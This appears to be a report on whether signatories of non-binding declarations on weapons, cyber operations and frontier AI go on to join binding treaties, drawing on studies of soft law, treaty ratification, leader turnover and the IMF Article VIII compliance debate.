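# Do Signatories of Non-Binding Technology Declarations Go On to Binding Cooperation?

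## What non-binding declarations are and what can follow them

A non-binding declaration, which diplomats also call a political commitment, is a written public commitment by states or companies that creates no legal obligation. Governments issue them on almost every subject of foreign policy, and since the 1990s groups of governments have issued them on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons, cyber operations and artificial intelligence. Companies have also made pledges about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of these texts led to a treaty within two years, while others still have no legal successor after a decade. Observers would like to know whether a government that signs one will keep its promise, support a binding version, join one, or do none of these.

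### The terms

The Atlantic Charter of 1941 is a famous non-binding declaration. Roosevelt and Churchill announced it as a statement of aims for the postwar world, and the United States held that it had no force in international law. In this report, to endorse such a text is to add one's name to it, as governments have done with the Artemis Accords, a 2020 text on the peaceful exploration of space. Governments sign non-binding texts as well as treaties, but the report uses the word "signature" only for treaties so that readers don't confuse the two acts.

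A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a state that breaks one may owe reparations or face lawful countermeasures. A state usually signs a treaty first, to announce that it intends to join, and then ratifies it, often after a vote at home. Ratification makes the state a party, with a legal duty to comply. President Carter signed SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting nuclear arms, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty cutting strategic warheads in May 2002, and both states ratified it after the US Senate and the Russian Duma consented the following spring.

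Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text is binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes several such disputes. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In the 1990s the United States thought certain defence memoranda were binding, but Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom thought they were not. Some lawyers decide by looking at what the parties intended, others by looking at the text, its subject and its context. A single document can also contain both binding and non-binding promises. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but its clause on national emission targets uses "should" where a binding clause would use "shall".

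Soft law is hard to define. Most writers use the term for promises that resemble law but fall short of it, such as the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital. Its drafters did not intend it to have legal force, but national regulators wrote it into binding rules. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) include both non-binding interpretations of legal rules and promises that create expectations about future conduct. They place soft law on a spectrum between a full treaty and a purely political position, and use SALT II to show how hard it is to separate soft law from politics. The Reagan administration told Moscow in 1982 that it would not ratify the treaty, yet both sides followed its limits for several years, each for as long as the other did.

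Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, objects to the term "soft law". He argues that promises can be deep or shallow and monitoring strict or absent, but a text is either a treaty or a pledge. He points out that negotiators almost never call their own work soft law, and that nobody calls a constitutional rule soft just because courts are unlikely to enforce it. This binary is the better starting point for tracing who moves from a declaration to a treaty, because a spectrum has no clear point at which that move occurs. Non-binding texts can still be precise, so Bradley and colleagues define their subject by legal status alone, and their collection includes precise promises as well as empty ones.

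The disagreement continued on a law blog. In *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), Raustiala summarized Guzman's position as the idea that a treaty is a promise on special red paper, which everyone understands to be really serious, and agreed with it to a degree. Guzman replied in *Why Isn’t There More Soft Law?* (Opinio Juris, 2008) that soft-law agreements almost never include dispute procedures. Later US data fit that claim poorly. In Bradley and colleagues' collection, 24% of formal non-binding agreements mention dispute resolution and 65% have a clause on termination or withdrawal, though a mention of disputes may be only a promise to talk.

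### Why governments leave the law out

The most obvious reason to choose a non-binding agreement is speed. A US agency that wants a binding agreement needs the State Department's approval before negotiating it and again before concluding it. An official of the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the review of a non-binding agreement was an exchange of emails in which the department might ask to change "shall" to "intend to". Foreign partners have similar incentives, because regulators in Canada, Australia and India often cannot conclude a binding agreement on their own authority, and referring one to the national government can take years.

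Flexibility is an equally important reason to choose a non-binding text. An Environmental Protection Agency official explained that her office prefers such texts because Congress might cut funding for the work. Guzman and Meyer argue that when states are unsure whether today's rule will suit them later, a non-binding rule lets a leading state depart from it and bring the others along, which may be quicker than renegotiating a treaty. A non-binding rule also makes cheating easier, so it is worthwhile only where the gain from better rules outweighs the loss from cheating.

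Governments may also choose a non-binding form to avoid a vote at home. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, and Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress in 2015 that getting one through had become "physically impossible". Presidents have sent the Senate fewer treaties over time, from about 23 a year under Clinton to 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Obama. The difficulty of winning Senate consent only partly explains the use of non-binding forms, because a president can make many binding agreements without the Senate. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 binding executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. The non-binding form becomes attractive when the subject lies beyond the president's own powers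 and Congress is hostile, as was the case for the Obama administration with both the Iran deal and the Paris emission targets.

Guzman and Meyer also argue that governments choose soft forms to limit the losses from a breach. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and invites retaliation, but neither loss compensates the victim. A heavier penalty therefore deters some breaches but increases the joint loss from those that still occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach does 10 units of net damage. Under a declaration, the chance of a breach is 20%, and reputation and retaliation add 2 units of loss, so the expected joint loss is 0.20 × 12, or 2.4. Under a treaty, they add 10 units. If the treaty reduces the chance of breach only to 15%, the expected loss is 0.15 × 20, or 3, and the two governments do better with the declaration. If it reduces the chance to 5%, the expected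 loss is 1, and they should prefer the treaty. On this account, a soft form suits promises that governments might break even under a treaty.

Finally, a declaration can attract participants who would refuse a treaty. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states often prefer arrangements that negotiators have softened with weaker obligations, less precise wording or a smaller role for outside judges. Bradley and colleagues think the United States probably could not have joined the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement if the contested parts had been binding.

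All this makes non-binding agreements less credible, and officials know it. When they badly want the other side to keep its commitments, they tend to ask for a binding text. Bush first proposed a non-binding deal on the warhead cuts, but Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to make sure the Americans followed through. Some officials see non-binding agreements as a first step. A lawyer in the Justice Department's antitrust division called them "trust-building exercises", useful with China, India or Russia, and said a binding agreement might follow. This is one official's hope, and there is no count of how often a binding agreement did follow.

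### How common the form has become

Until recently nobody knew how many non-binding agreements the United States had made, because no office kept a list. Bradley and colleagues built one from public records, information requests to more than twenty agencies and three lawsuits. It contains more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies, and more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, which leaders issue after meetings. The number of formal non-binding agreements made each year rose over the three decades covered, faster from the late 2000s, while binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

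The exact rate of growth in non-binding agreements is somewhat uncertain. Older records are harder to find, which exaggerates growth, and the Defense Department identified 6,000 documents that might fit the request but had released only several hundred. The increase itself is more certain, since nearly every official interviewed reported it, as did most of the foreign experts surveyed. In Mexico, for example, 70% of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are now non-binding. The Dutch respondent had seen no increase.

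Most of these texts are also very different from a multilateral declaration on weapons. About 57% of the formal agreements concern cooperation between regulators and 53% the exchange of information (many do both). A memorandum with Canada on counterfeit alcohol and tobacco is typical, and it would be odd to count it as a failure because it never became a treaty. The figures therefore show that non-binding texts are common, but not how often declarations become law.

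Official records of non-binding instruments should improve, but with a gap that matters for arms control. Since September 2023 the executive branch has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, under rules that the State Department (2023) issued that October. Bradley notes that the law exempts instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) counted a combined total of 311 binding agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, of which 90 reached Congress late.

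### Three outcomes that people run together

When people say that a declaration "worked", they may mean that its endorsers kept their promises, helped to open treaty negotiations, or joined a treaty and obeyed it. Endorsers can do any one or two of these without the rest.

States can keep a promise without a treaty in force. The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II for years even though it was not in force. A promise can also become law within a country while remaining non-binding between countries. Congress did this with the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of trade, by writing it into US law.

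Supporting negotiations means taking a diplomatic step, such as voting for a mandate or proposing a text. Andreas Zimmermann and Nora Jauer, whom Bradley and colleagues cite, credit two declarations by Baltic Sea states, in 1988 and 1992, with preparing the way for the binding 1992 convention on that sea's environment. But supporting talks commits a government to less than joining the resulting agreement does. A government may back negotiations to weaken the result, or because it expects someone else to block them.

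Joining a treaty and complying with it is the most demanding outcome, but even here the number of members can mislead. No nuclear-armed state belongs to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, doubts that a treaty has much global effect when key states boycotted the negotiations, but grants that a treaty with few members can still have legal significance. A declaration's conversion rate, the share of its endorsers that later join the related binding instrument, therefore measures only one outcome. It leaves out those who joined without endorsing, and it does not show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

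The test for companies is slightly different because they do not ratify laws and are bound by them without having to consent. The comparable evidence is whether a company that made a pledge supported or opposed a bill to make that pledge compulsory, and whether it complied if the bill became law.

### Who can stop a treaty

After a declaration, states that want a treaty have to negotiate it in a forum with a decision rule. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block an outcome. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, works this way. Its parties have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. In 2006 a group of CCW parties proposed negotiating there on cluster munitions. The ban on these weapons came in 2008 from a separate process, and the CCW's own weaker draft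 failed in 2011.

In a forum that decides by majority vote, the majority can overrule states that object to starting treaty negotiations. In December 2019, the UN General Assembly voted to begin work on a cybercrime treaty over the objections of the United States and the European Union. A majority can also adopt a text, but each state still decides whether to ratify it. Choosing a forum therefore partly means weighing the risk that a consensus rule will prevent a treaty against the risk that objectors will never join one adopted by majority vote.

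It is debatable how much the consensus rule is to blame for the lack of treaties. Kravik, a treaty lawyer in Norway's foreign ministry, mainly blames the great powers' inability to agree on new binding rules. The law of the sea has kept developing, which Kravik attributes to three factors: broad commitment to the existing rules, a spread of rights that gives weaker states some leverage, and the avoidance of consensus-only forums. Because all three were present at once, it is hard to say what changing the voting rule alone would achieve. It would at least expose more of the governments that don't want a treaty, since they can safely call for one when another state is certain to veto it.

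The table lists the main declarations on weapons, cyber operations and AI. Its last column gives the main binding instrument that followed on the same subject, whether or not the declaration helped cause it. Later sections track the endorsers of these declarations.

| Declaration | Date | Subject | Endorsers | Binding instrument that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Declaration | October 1996 | Anti-personnel landmines | States | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 |
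| Oslo Declaration | February 2007 | Cluster munitions | States | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
| Humanitarian Pledge | December 2014 | Nuclear weapons | States | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 |
| UN norms of responsible state behaviour | 2015 | Cyber operations | All UN member states | None |
| Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace | November 2018 | Cyber operations | States, companies and civil society groups | None |
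| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | February 2023 | Military AI, including autonomous weapons | States | None |
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Frontier AI | Companies | California's SB 53, 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Frontier AI | States and the European Union | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Frontier AI | Companies | California's SB 53, 2025 |

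## What a signature reveals about the signer

A state's endorsement of a declaration may help an observer predict whether the state will join a later treaty on the same subject. The observer starts with an estimate, perhaps based on how often similar states join similar treaties. The endorsement should change that estimate less if states that will never join a treaty are also likely to endorse, and not at all if they endorse as readily as states that will join.

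### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Updating then takes a single multiplication:

odds of joining after endorsement = odds of joining before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of eventual joiners that endorse, divided by the share of eventual non-joiners that endorse. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

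In a hypothetical example, a declaration asks for very little, and an observer starts by giving a state a 30% chance of joining the later treaty. Of the eventual joiners, 90% endorse the declaration, but so do 60% of the non-joiners. An endorsement therefore multiplies the odds of joining by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which raises them from 0.43 to 0.64 and the chance of joining to about 39%. A refusal, which comes from 10% of joiners and 40% of non-joiners, multiplies the odds by 0.25 and lowers the chance to about 10%.

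Now suppose the text is more demanding, so that 70% of joiners endorse it but only 10% of non-joiners do. The ratio of these shares is 7, and an endorsement raises the estimated chance of joining from 30% to 75%. A refusal lowers it from 30% to 12.5%. If every state endorses, both shares are 100%, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%.

With the easy text, an endorsement added only nine points to the estimate, while a refusal took away twenty. A government that won't sign even an easy declaration probably has a serious objection, so the list of those who stayed out can be more useful than the list of endorsers. This only holds if the absentees actually refused. A small foreign ministry may miss a declaration because nobody had time to read it, and some governments never receive an invitation. The more such cases there are, the less an observer can infer from absence.

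### Working from a two-by-two table

For a real declaration, an observer can count states in four groups, according to whether they endorsed and whether they later joined. Here is the easy declaration again, with 100 imaginary states:

| | Later joined | Did not join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| Did not endorse | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Endorsers make up 27 of the 30 in the "joined" column and 42 of the 70 in the "did not join" column, so the likelihood ratio is 27/30 divided by 42/70, or 1.5. The conversion rate is 39%, because 27 of the 69 endorsers in the top row joined.

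A high conversion rate can be misleading because it depends on how popular the treaty is. Suppose 80 of the 100 states join, and joiners and non-joiners endorse at the same rates as before. Then 72 joiners and 12 non-joiners endorse, and the conversion rate is 86%. The likelihood ratio is still 1.5, and an observer who knew nothing about the declaration would already have put a state's chance of joining at 80%. A conversion rate is therefore informative only when compared with the overall rate of joining or the rate among states that did not endorse (here 50%).

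The ratio can also mislead if it only reflects something the observer already knew. In a hypothetical example, two regions have 50 states each. In the first, 40 states join the treaty, and 90% of both joiners and non-joiners endorse the declaration. In the second, 10 states join, and 30% of both groups endorse. The ratio is 1 within each region, but across both regions 39 of 50 joiners endorse, compared with 21 of 50 non-joiners, a ratio of about 1.9. An observer who knows a state's region should ignore the combined ratio, because within a region endorsement doesn't help predict whether a state will join.

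Regions may differ in how often they ratify the agreements they sign. Schulz and Levick (2023) examined 179 states and 245 agreements in *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation*. They found that Latin American states were no worse at this than European and North American ones, and that any shortfall was more evident in East Asia, Africa and the English-speaking Caribbean.

The table should also be read with care because the numbers are small and the treaty is new. Only three states joined without endorsing, and if two of them had endorsed, the ratio for refusal would drop from 0.25 to 0.08. Some of the states in the "did not join" column are just slow to join.

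### Cheap and costly signals

A government with no plan to join a treaty will still endorse a declaration if it gains more from the praise than it loses by endorsing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the praise is worth 5 units to any government. If a sincere government loses 1 unit by endorsing and an insincere one loses 3, because staying out of the treaty later would embarrass it, both endorse and the observer learns nothing. If the losses are 2 and 8, only the sincere government endorses. If each would lose 6, neither endorses, and the observer again learns nothing. To be informative, a declaration must therefore impose greater losses on insincere governments than on sincere ones, not just large losses on both. A deadline for opening treaty talks should have this effect, as should a promise that outsiders can check, since a government that intended to act anyway gives up little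 by accepting them.

By this standard, signing a treaty should be better evidence than endorsing a declaration. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify. Nazarova (2022) notes in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements* that critics find this duty vague and ineffective. A signature also creates some pressure at home. Elsig and Milewicz argue in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that a legislature that declines to ratify a signed treaty must give voters and treaty partners convincing reasons.

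Nazarova also measured how well signature predicts ratification, by following 203 countries and 52 environmental treaties between 1975 and 2017. Countries that had signed a treaty ratified it at a rate 49% higher than those that had not, after allowing for wealth, trade, democracy and the electoral calendar. Countries can also join without signing, through accession. If 5% of the remaining non-signers joined each year, about 40% of non-signers would be parties after ten years, compared with 54% of signers. The difference is useful but hardly decisive, and part of it probably arises because countries that already want a treaty are the ones that sign it.

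A signature can even be evidence that a state will not keep its promise. States are usually assumed to join only the institutions whose rules they intend to follow, but *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) uses a model of authoritarian governments to show when this assumption fails. If the governments least likely to keep a promise were also the most eager to make it, the likelihood ratio for keeping it would fall below 1.

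### Where states drop out

Signing a treaty without ever ratifying it is fairly unusual. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) covers 350 treaties deposited with the United Nations since 1945, and only 7% of its entries are signatures without ratification. That figure somewhat understates how often signers fail to ratify, because the entries include states that joined by accession and never signed. The share is also much higher for some treaties. According to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), 21 of the 95 signatories of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had not ratified it by 2026.

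One reason for the shortfall is that different people control signature and ratification. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a UN convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131, but many of those states were slow to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz attribute such gaps partly to diplomats, who advise on signature but have little say in ratification. Diplomats who helped to write a text want it to succeed, and after months of trading concessions they feel some obligation to the other negotiators. A Brazilian negotiator of a protocol on biosafety recalled that Brazil was happy with one article because it repeated, almost word for word, instructions that the delegation had hesitated to put forward.

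Elsig and Milewicz tested the idea on 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. Each additional diplomat at a state's UN mission in New York was associated with a 0.8% to 1.9% higher likelihood of signing, but with no significant change in the likelihood of ratifying. Mission size is a crude measure of involvement and closely tracks national power. For 13 prominent treaties, they could count the delegates each state sent to the talks. Each additional delegate was associated with a 1.5% to 5.3% higher likelihood of signing, while the link with ratification disappeared once they added controls.

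An observer should therefore discount the signature of a state that sent a large team to the talks, and not assume that a state that sent nobody is hostile. The discount should probably be larger for a declaration than for a treaty, because diplomats can draft a declaration and governments can endorse it without a vote at home.

States are also less likely to ratify a treaty when its terms are stricter. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, studied 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000. They counted a treaty as hard if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The 1992 UN climate convention has only a dispute procedure and so counts as soft, while the Kyoto Protocol has all three. In any given year, the odds that a country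 would ratify were almost 24% lower for a hard treaty than for a soft one. The absolute difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, because no ratification took place in more than 99% of the yearly observations, but it accumulates over decades and across many countries.

Domestic approval rules also matter, but only when they are demanding. Spilker and Koubi found no significant effect where a legislature had to approve a treaty by simple majority. Where it needed a supermajority, the odds of ratification were about a third lower, and the United States alone did not account for this result. The predicted chance of ratification was more than twice as high for a soft treaty needing a simple majority as for a hard treaty needing a supermajority. Other countries' ratifications had the largest effects. The more states had already ratified, the more likely the next was to do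 so, so an observer's starting estimate should rise with the number of ratifications.

Whether hard terms deter states from arms control treaties is less clear. Spilker and Koubi expect their result to apply less where states can answer a violation in kind, as they often can with weapons but not with pollution. Their measure also records how precise a target is, not how much a state would have to change to meet it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 128 arms control agreements during a two-day research event and found no significant relationship between a treaty's design and the share of signatories that had failed to ratify. If anything, that share was slightly smaller for agreements with more ways of verifying compliance.

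That result does not show that strict terms are harmless, because the shortfall covers only states that signed. A strict treaty may deter doubtful states from signing. Its signatories would then be mostly determined states, and nearly all of them would ratify, even if the treaty had few members. The dataset also records a 100% shortfall for the Iran nuclear deal, which needed no ratification.

Democracies seem particularly wary of hard terms. In *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) classified 213 global environmental treaties, using a similar but slightly stricter test of hardness. The predicted chance of a hard design was about 25% for a treaty with only democratic members and 64% for a treaty with none. They argue that voters can punish a leader who breaks an international promise, so democratic leaders avoid promises they might not be able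 to keep. The data would look much the same if democracies joined the talks and weakened the treaties. Böhmelt and Butkutė counted members as of 2006, often decades after the drafting, so they cannot tell which of these happened.

Spilker and Koubi found that democracies ratify more environmental agreements than autocracies do, so democracies don't avoid treaties in general. But a democracy's endorsement of a non-binding declaration is a poor guide to whether it will accept a binding treaty. A democracy that does accept one has probably decided first that it can comply, which makes it hard to tell whether treaties constrain their members or only attract states that would have complied anyway.

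Signatures may also influence people other than the observer. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) studied domestic veto players, the legislators and others whose consent a government needs to ratify a treaty. Veto players often know little about a treaty's subject, so public signatures from several well-informed governments may persuade them that the issue is important and lead them to consent. The paper models this as a signalling game and tests the model on 126 environmental agreements. Ratification was more likely when the signatories included countries with a lot of knowledge, either in general or of the issue.

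In this account, a signature is evidence of how important the treaty's subject is, whatever the signer intends to do. A list of expert endorsers might therefore help a later treaty win parliamentary approval, even if each endorsement alone is weak evidence about the state that gave it. The test covered only treaty signatures, so this remains a conjecture for declarations.

### When the government changes

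An endorsement is evidence about the government that gave it. Brazil signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under President Michel Temer, but ratification stopped under Jair Bolsonaro and resumed under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement regulating weapons sales that an earlier administration had signed but the country had never ratified.

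Such reversals fit a broader pattern. In *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, Bohmelt (2019) studied multilateral treaties since the Cold War and leaders whose predecessors had plausibly supported ratification. Ratification became less likely when the new leader relied on different social groups for support. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) make a similar argument about foreign policy in general: change depends on whether the new leader represents different interests, so a successor with the same supporters may carry on much as before.

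In the earlier example, the observer put a state's chance of joining at 75% after it endorsed the demanding declaration. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a government with different supporters will take office before ratification, and that the endorsement is no evidence about what the new government will do. The new government's chance of joining is then the original 30%, and the overall estimate falls to 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 30%, or 57%. If the new government is hostile and has only a 10% chance of joining, the estimate is 49%. Once the new government has taken office, the old endorsement no longer affects the estimate, which becomes 30%, or 10% if the government is hostile. A long wait between declaration and treaty makes such a change of government more likely.

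Evidence on foreign policy as a whole suggests that democracies do not give the least reliable signals, even though they change leaders regularly. Leeds and Mattes studied changes of leader between 1918 and 2018 and, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*, found that policy was more consistent in democracies than elsewhere. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, likewise found that non-democracies were especially likely to shift their voting under a new leader. Leaders in these countries answer to a small group of supporters, and a new leader often brings in a different group.

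A new leader's party is not a reliable guide to ratification either. Vignoli and Onderco found that democracies under left-wing leaders ratified treaties faster than those under right-wing leaders, but found no such gap among non-democracies. Across their whole dataset, the difference between left and right became negligible after the Cold War. It is more useful to ask whether the new government's supporters want the particular treaty.

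A new government can also send its own signal. Nazarova separated signatures from the same electoral cycle as a treaty's adoption, probably by the government that had negotiated it, from signatures after a later election. Compared with countries that had not signed, the rate of ratification was 53% higher after a same-cycle signature and 44% higher after a later one, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In richer countries, a later signature had no significant effect by itself, but Nazarova could not show that its effect differed from that of an early one there either. So if a new government repeats its predecessor's endorsement, an observer has reason to treat it as fresh evidence.

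## Whether signing changes behaviour

A signature can help an observer predict what a state will do even if it doesn't influence the state. Governments that already intend to follow a rule are the most likely to sign up to it, and many would have followed it anyway. This effect is called screening, while constraint means that a government changes its conduct because it made the promise. The difference matters little for a forecast, since either effect can raise the likelihood ratio above 1, but it matters a great deal to a diplomat who drafts a declaration in the hope that armies or companies will act differently.

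Comparing signers with non-signers cannot establish whether signing changed the signers' behaviour or they would have behaved the same way anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, likens the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The sick would take it and the healthy would not, so comparing their health afterwards would reveal little about the drug. Medical researchers avoid this by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign treaties to states that way, so researchers have to estimate how each signer would have behaved had it not signed.

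### The dispute over one IMF rule

Scholars have argued longest over Article VIII of the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest on foreign loans, and must make foreign currency available for them. New members may keep their existing restrictions under transitional rules with no time limit, and some did so for decades. Acceptance is voluntary, legally binding and permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for it and rarely punishes a breach, so any effect should come mainly from reputation.

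*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, with an average of about 20 years of data per country. The model controlled for economic growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments, IMF loans and the time since a country last restricted payments. A country under the transitional rules had an 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country that had accepted Article VIII. The gap depended on how long ago the country had last restricted payments. It peaked at 27 percentage points after two years, shrank to about 2 points after five years and then disappeared. Simmons concluded that the commitment matters most in the early years, when a government has to convince investors that it will not restrict payments again.

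Von Stein reanalysed the same data and found that much of the change came before acceptance. Among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted. In those years they already behaved much like countries that had accepted. This fits the IMF's practice of encouraging members to remove their restrictions first and urging them to accept once they have largely done so.

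Simmons had allowed for economic conditions, but von Stein argued that some causes cannot be measured, such as how strongly a government believes in liberal economic policy. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, for whether a country accepts, whether an accepting country restricts payments, and whether a non-accepting country does. If the parts of acceptance and restriction that the equations leave unexplained are correlated, some unmeasured factor is probably influencing both. For accepting countries the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made them more likely to accept also made them less likely to restrict.

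Once the model allowed for this, acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them. By the second year the effect was almost zero, compared with 23 points under the standard method. Von Stein suggested that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because preparing to accept it takes enough political effort to deter them. On this account, the commitment does little to keep a country complying if the conditions that led it to accept later change.

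Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that accepts a rule in good faith will still meet unforeseen shocks. It should then try harder to comply than an uncommitted government in the same position, because it has staked its reputation. They also argued that reform before acceptance may be an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to accept wants to be sure it can comply. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of acceptance, which governments worried about their reputations should have avoided.

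Their statistical objection was more damaging. Von Stein's equation for acceptance included a variable that marked every year after a country had accepted. Only accepting countries can have such years, so the variable predicts acceptance perfectly, and a model of this type then has no valid solution. The problem was visible in the output, where the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of acceptance above 0.999999.

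Simmons and Hopkins also asked how much of the gap between the two studies came from selection. They reran von Stein's model with the correlations fixed at zero, as if no unmeasured factor influenced both decisions. For countries one year past their last restriction, the effect of acceptance was 16 points, compared with 13 when they let the correlations vary. When they used von Stein's method of handling time in Simmons's original model, its estimate for the same countries fell to 12 points. So selection explained little of the gap, but the original peak of 27 points depended heavily on how the model handled time. Even the estimate of 12 points is substantial, because it means acceptance cut the risk of a relapse from 24% to 11%.

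They made their own estimate by matching countries that accepted Article VIII with similar countries that did not. They divided the data into six-year windows and found 66 in which a country accepted in the fifth year. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of these among 1,634 windows without acceptance. The matched countries had restricted payments equally often in the four years before acceptance, and were alike on most economic measures and on signs of a will to liberalise, such as open capital markets and membership of the world trade system. Accepting countries were 17.7 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the year of acceptance and 24.2 points less likely the year after. Both estimates are very uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the year after runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points and the interval for the year of acceptance includes zero. Matching also removes only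 measured differences, so it cannot fully answer von Stein's concern.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tried to meet both sides' objections. Their model allows for unmeasured causes, as von Stein's did, but it tests many forms for the relationship between acceptance and restriction instead of assuming one. From 2,288 yearly observations, they estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among countries that had accepted, and would have lowered it by 10.5 points among those that had not. They took this difference as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. The constraint they found was smaller than Simmons had found but lasted longer, staying between 5 and 10 points for a decade.

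To separate cause from selection, Braumoeller and colleagues needed a variable that affects whether a country accepts but has no other influence on its restrictions. They used the share of all IMF members, and of countries in the same region, that had already accepted. Their result depends on the assumption that these shares meet that condition, which is open to doubt. Simmons had found that countries break the rule far more often when their neighbours do, which suggests that neighbours' choices influence restrictions directly.

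All four studies find some constraint soon after a country lifts its restrictions or accepts the rule, but they differ on how large it is and how long it lasts. A non-binding declaration would probably have a smaller effect, because Article VIII is precise and permanent, the IMF reviews compliance regularly, and investors have money at stake. Simmons and Hopkins also argue that joining a treaty puts more of a government's reputation at risk than announcing a policy does.

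### When compliance is easy

States keep most of the treaties they join, and some scholars have concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged this conclusion in a well-known paper, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that high compliance may only show that states choose undemanding treaties. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it.

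Ranking agreements by compliance rate can place one that changes nothing above one that reduces emissions. Suppose a country would emit 95 units of a pollutant without an agreement. It would fully comply with a cap of 100 units without changing its behaviour. If a cap of 70 led it to emit 80, it would break its promise but still cut its emissions by 15 units.

Europe's acid rain agreements come close to the first case. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, report that 21 governments promised in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions to at least 30% below 1980 levels by 1995. The signatories met the target. However, most West European governments had committed to major cuts before the target was negotiated, and France had calculated that its nuclear power programme would reduce its emissions anyway. Britain, Poland and the United States, which would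 have found the target harder to accept, did not sign.

If every endorser of a declaration keeps a promise to "promote dialogue", an observer learns almost nothing about whether the promise had any effect. A demanding declaration can greatly improve governments' behaviour even if some of them breach it, but detecting that improvement requires an estimate of what they would have done otherwise.

### Aspirational goals in environmental treaties

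Benveniste and colleagues also carried out one of the broadest tests of non-binding promises. They assembled 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues and looked for "aspirational goals", which they defined as specific, ambitious and not legally binding. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Of the 204 agreements with a specific and ambitious goal, 111 also set binding technical targets for the same purpose. Any change in policy might have come from those targets, so the researchers excluded these agreements, leaving 93. After setting aside small local problems, they had eight issues to study in detail.

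They required only that governments set up a way to measure progress and make costly policy changes beyond what anyone would have expected without the goal, whether or not governments reached it. On five issues (ocean fisheries, plant pests, smoke haze in Southeast Asia, desertification and climate change before Paris), they found no such change, or too little to credit to the goal. The haze agreement dates from 2002, but Indonesia, the dominant country in the region, did not ratify it until 2014, and the coordinating centre it called for opened only in 2023.

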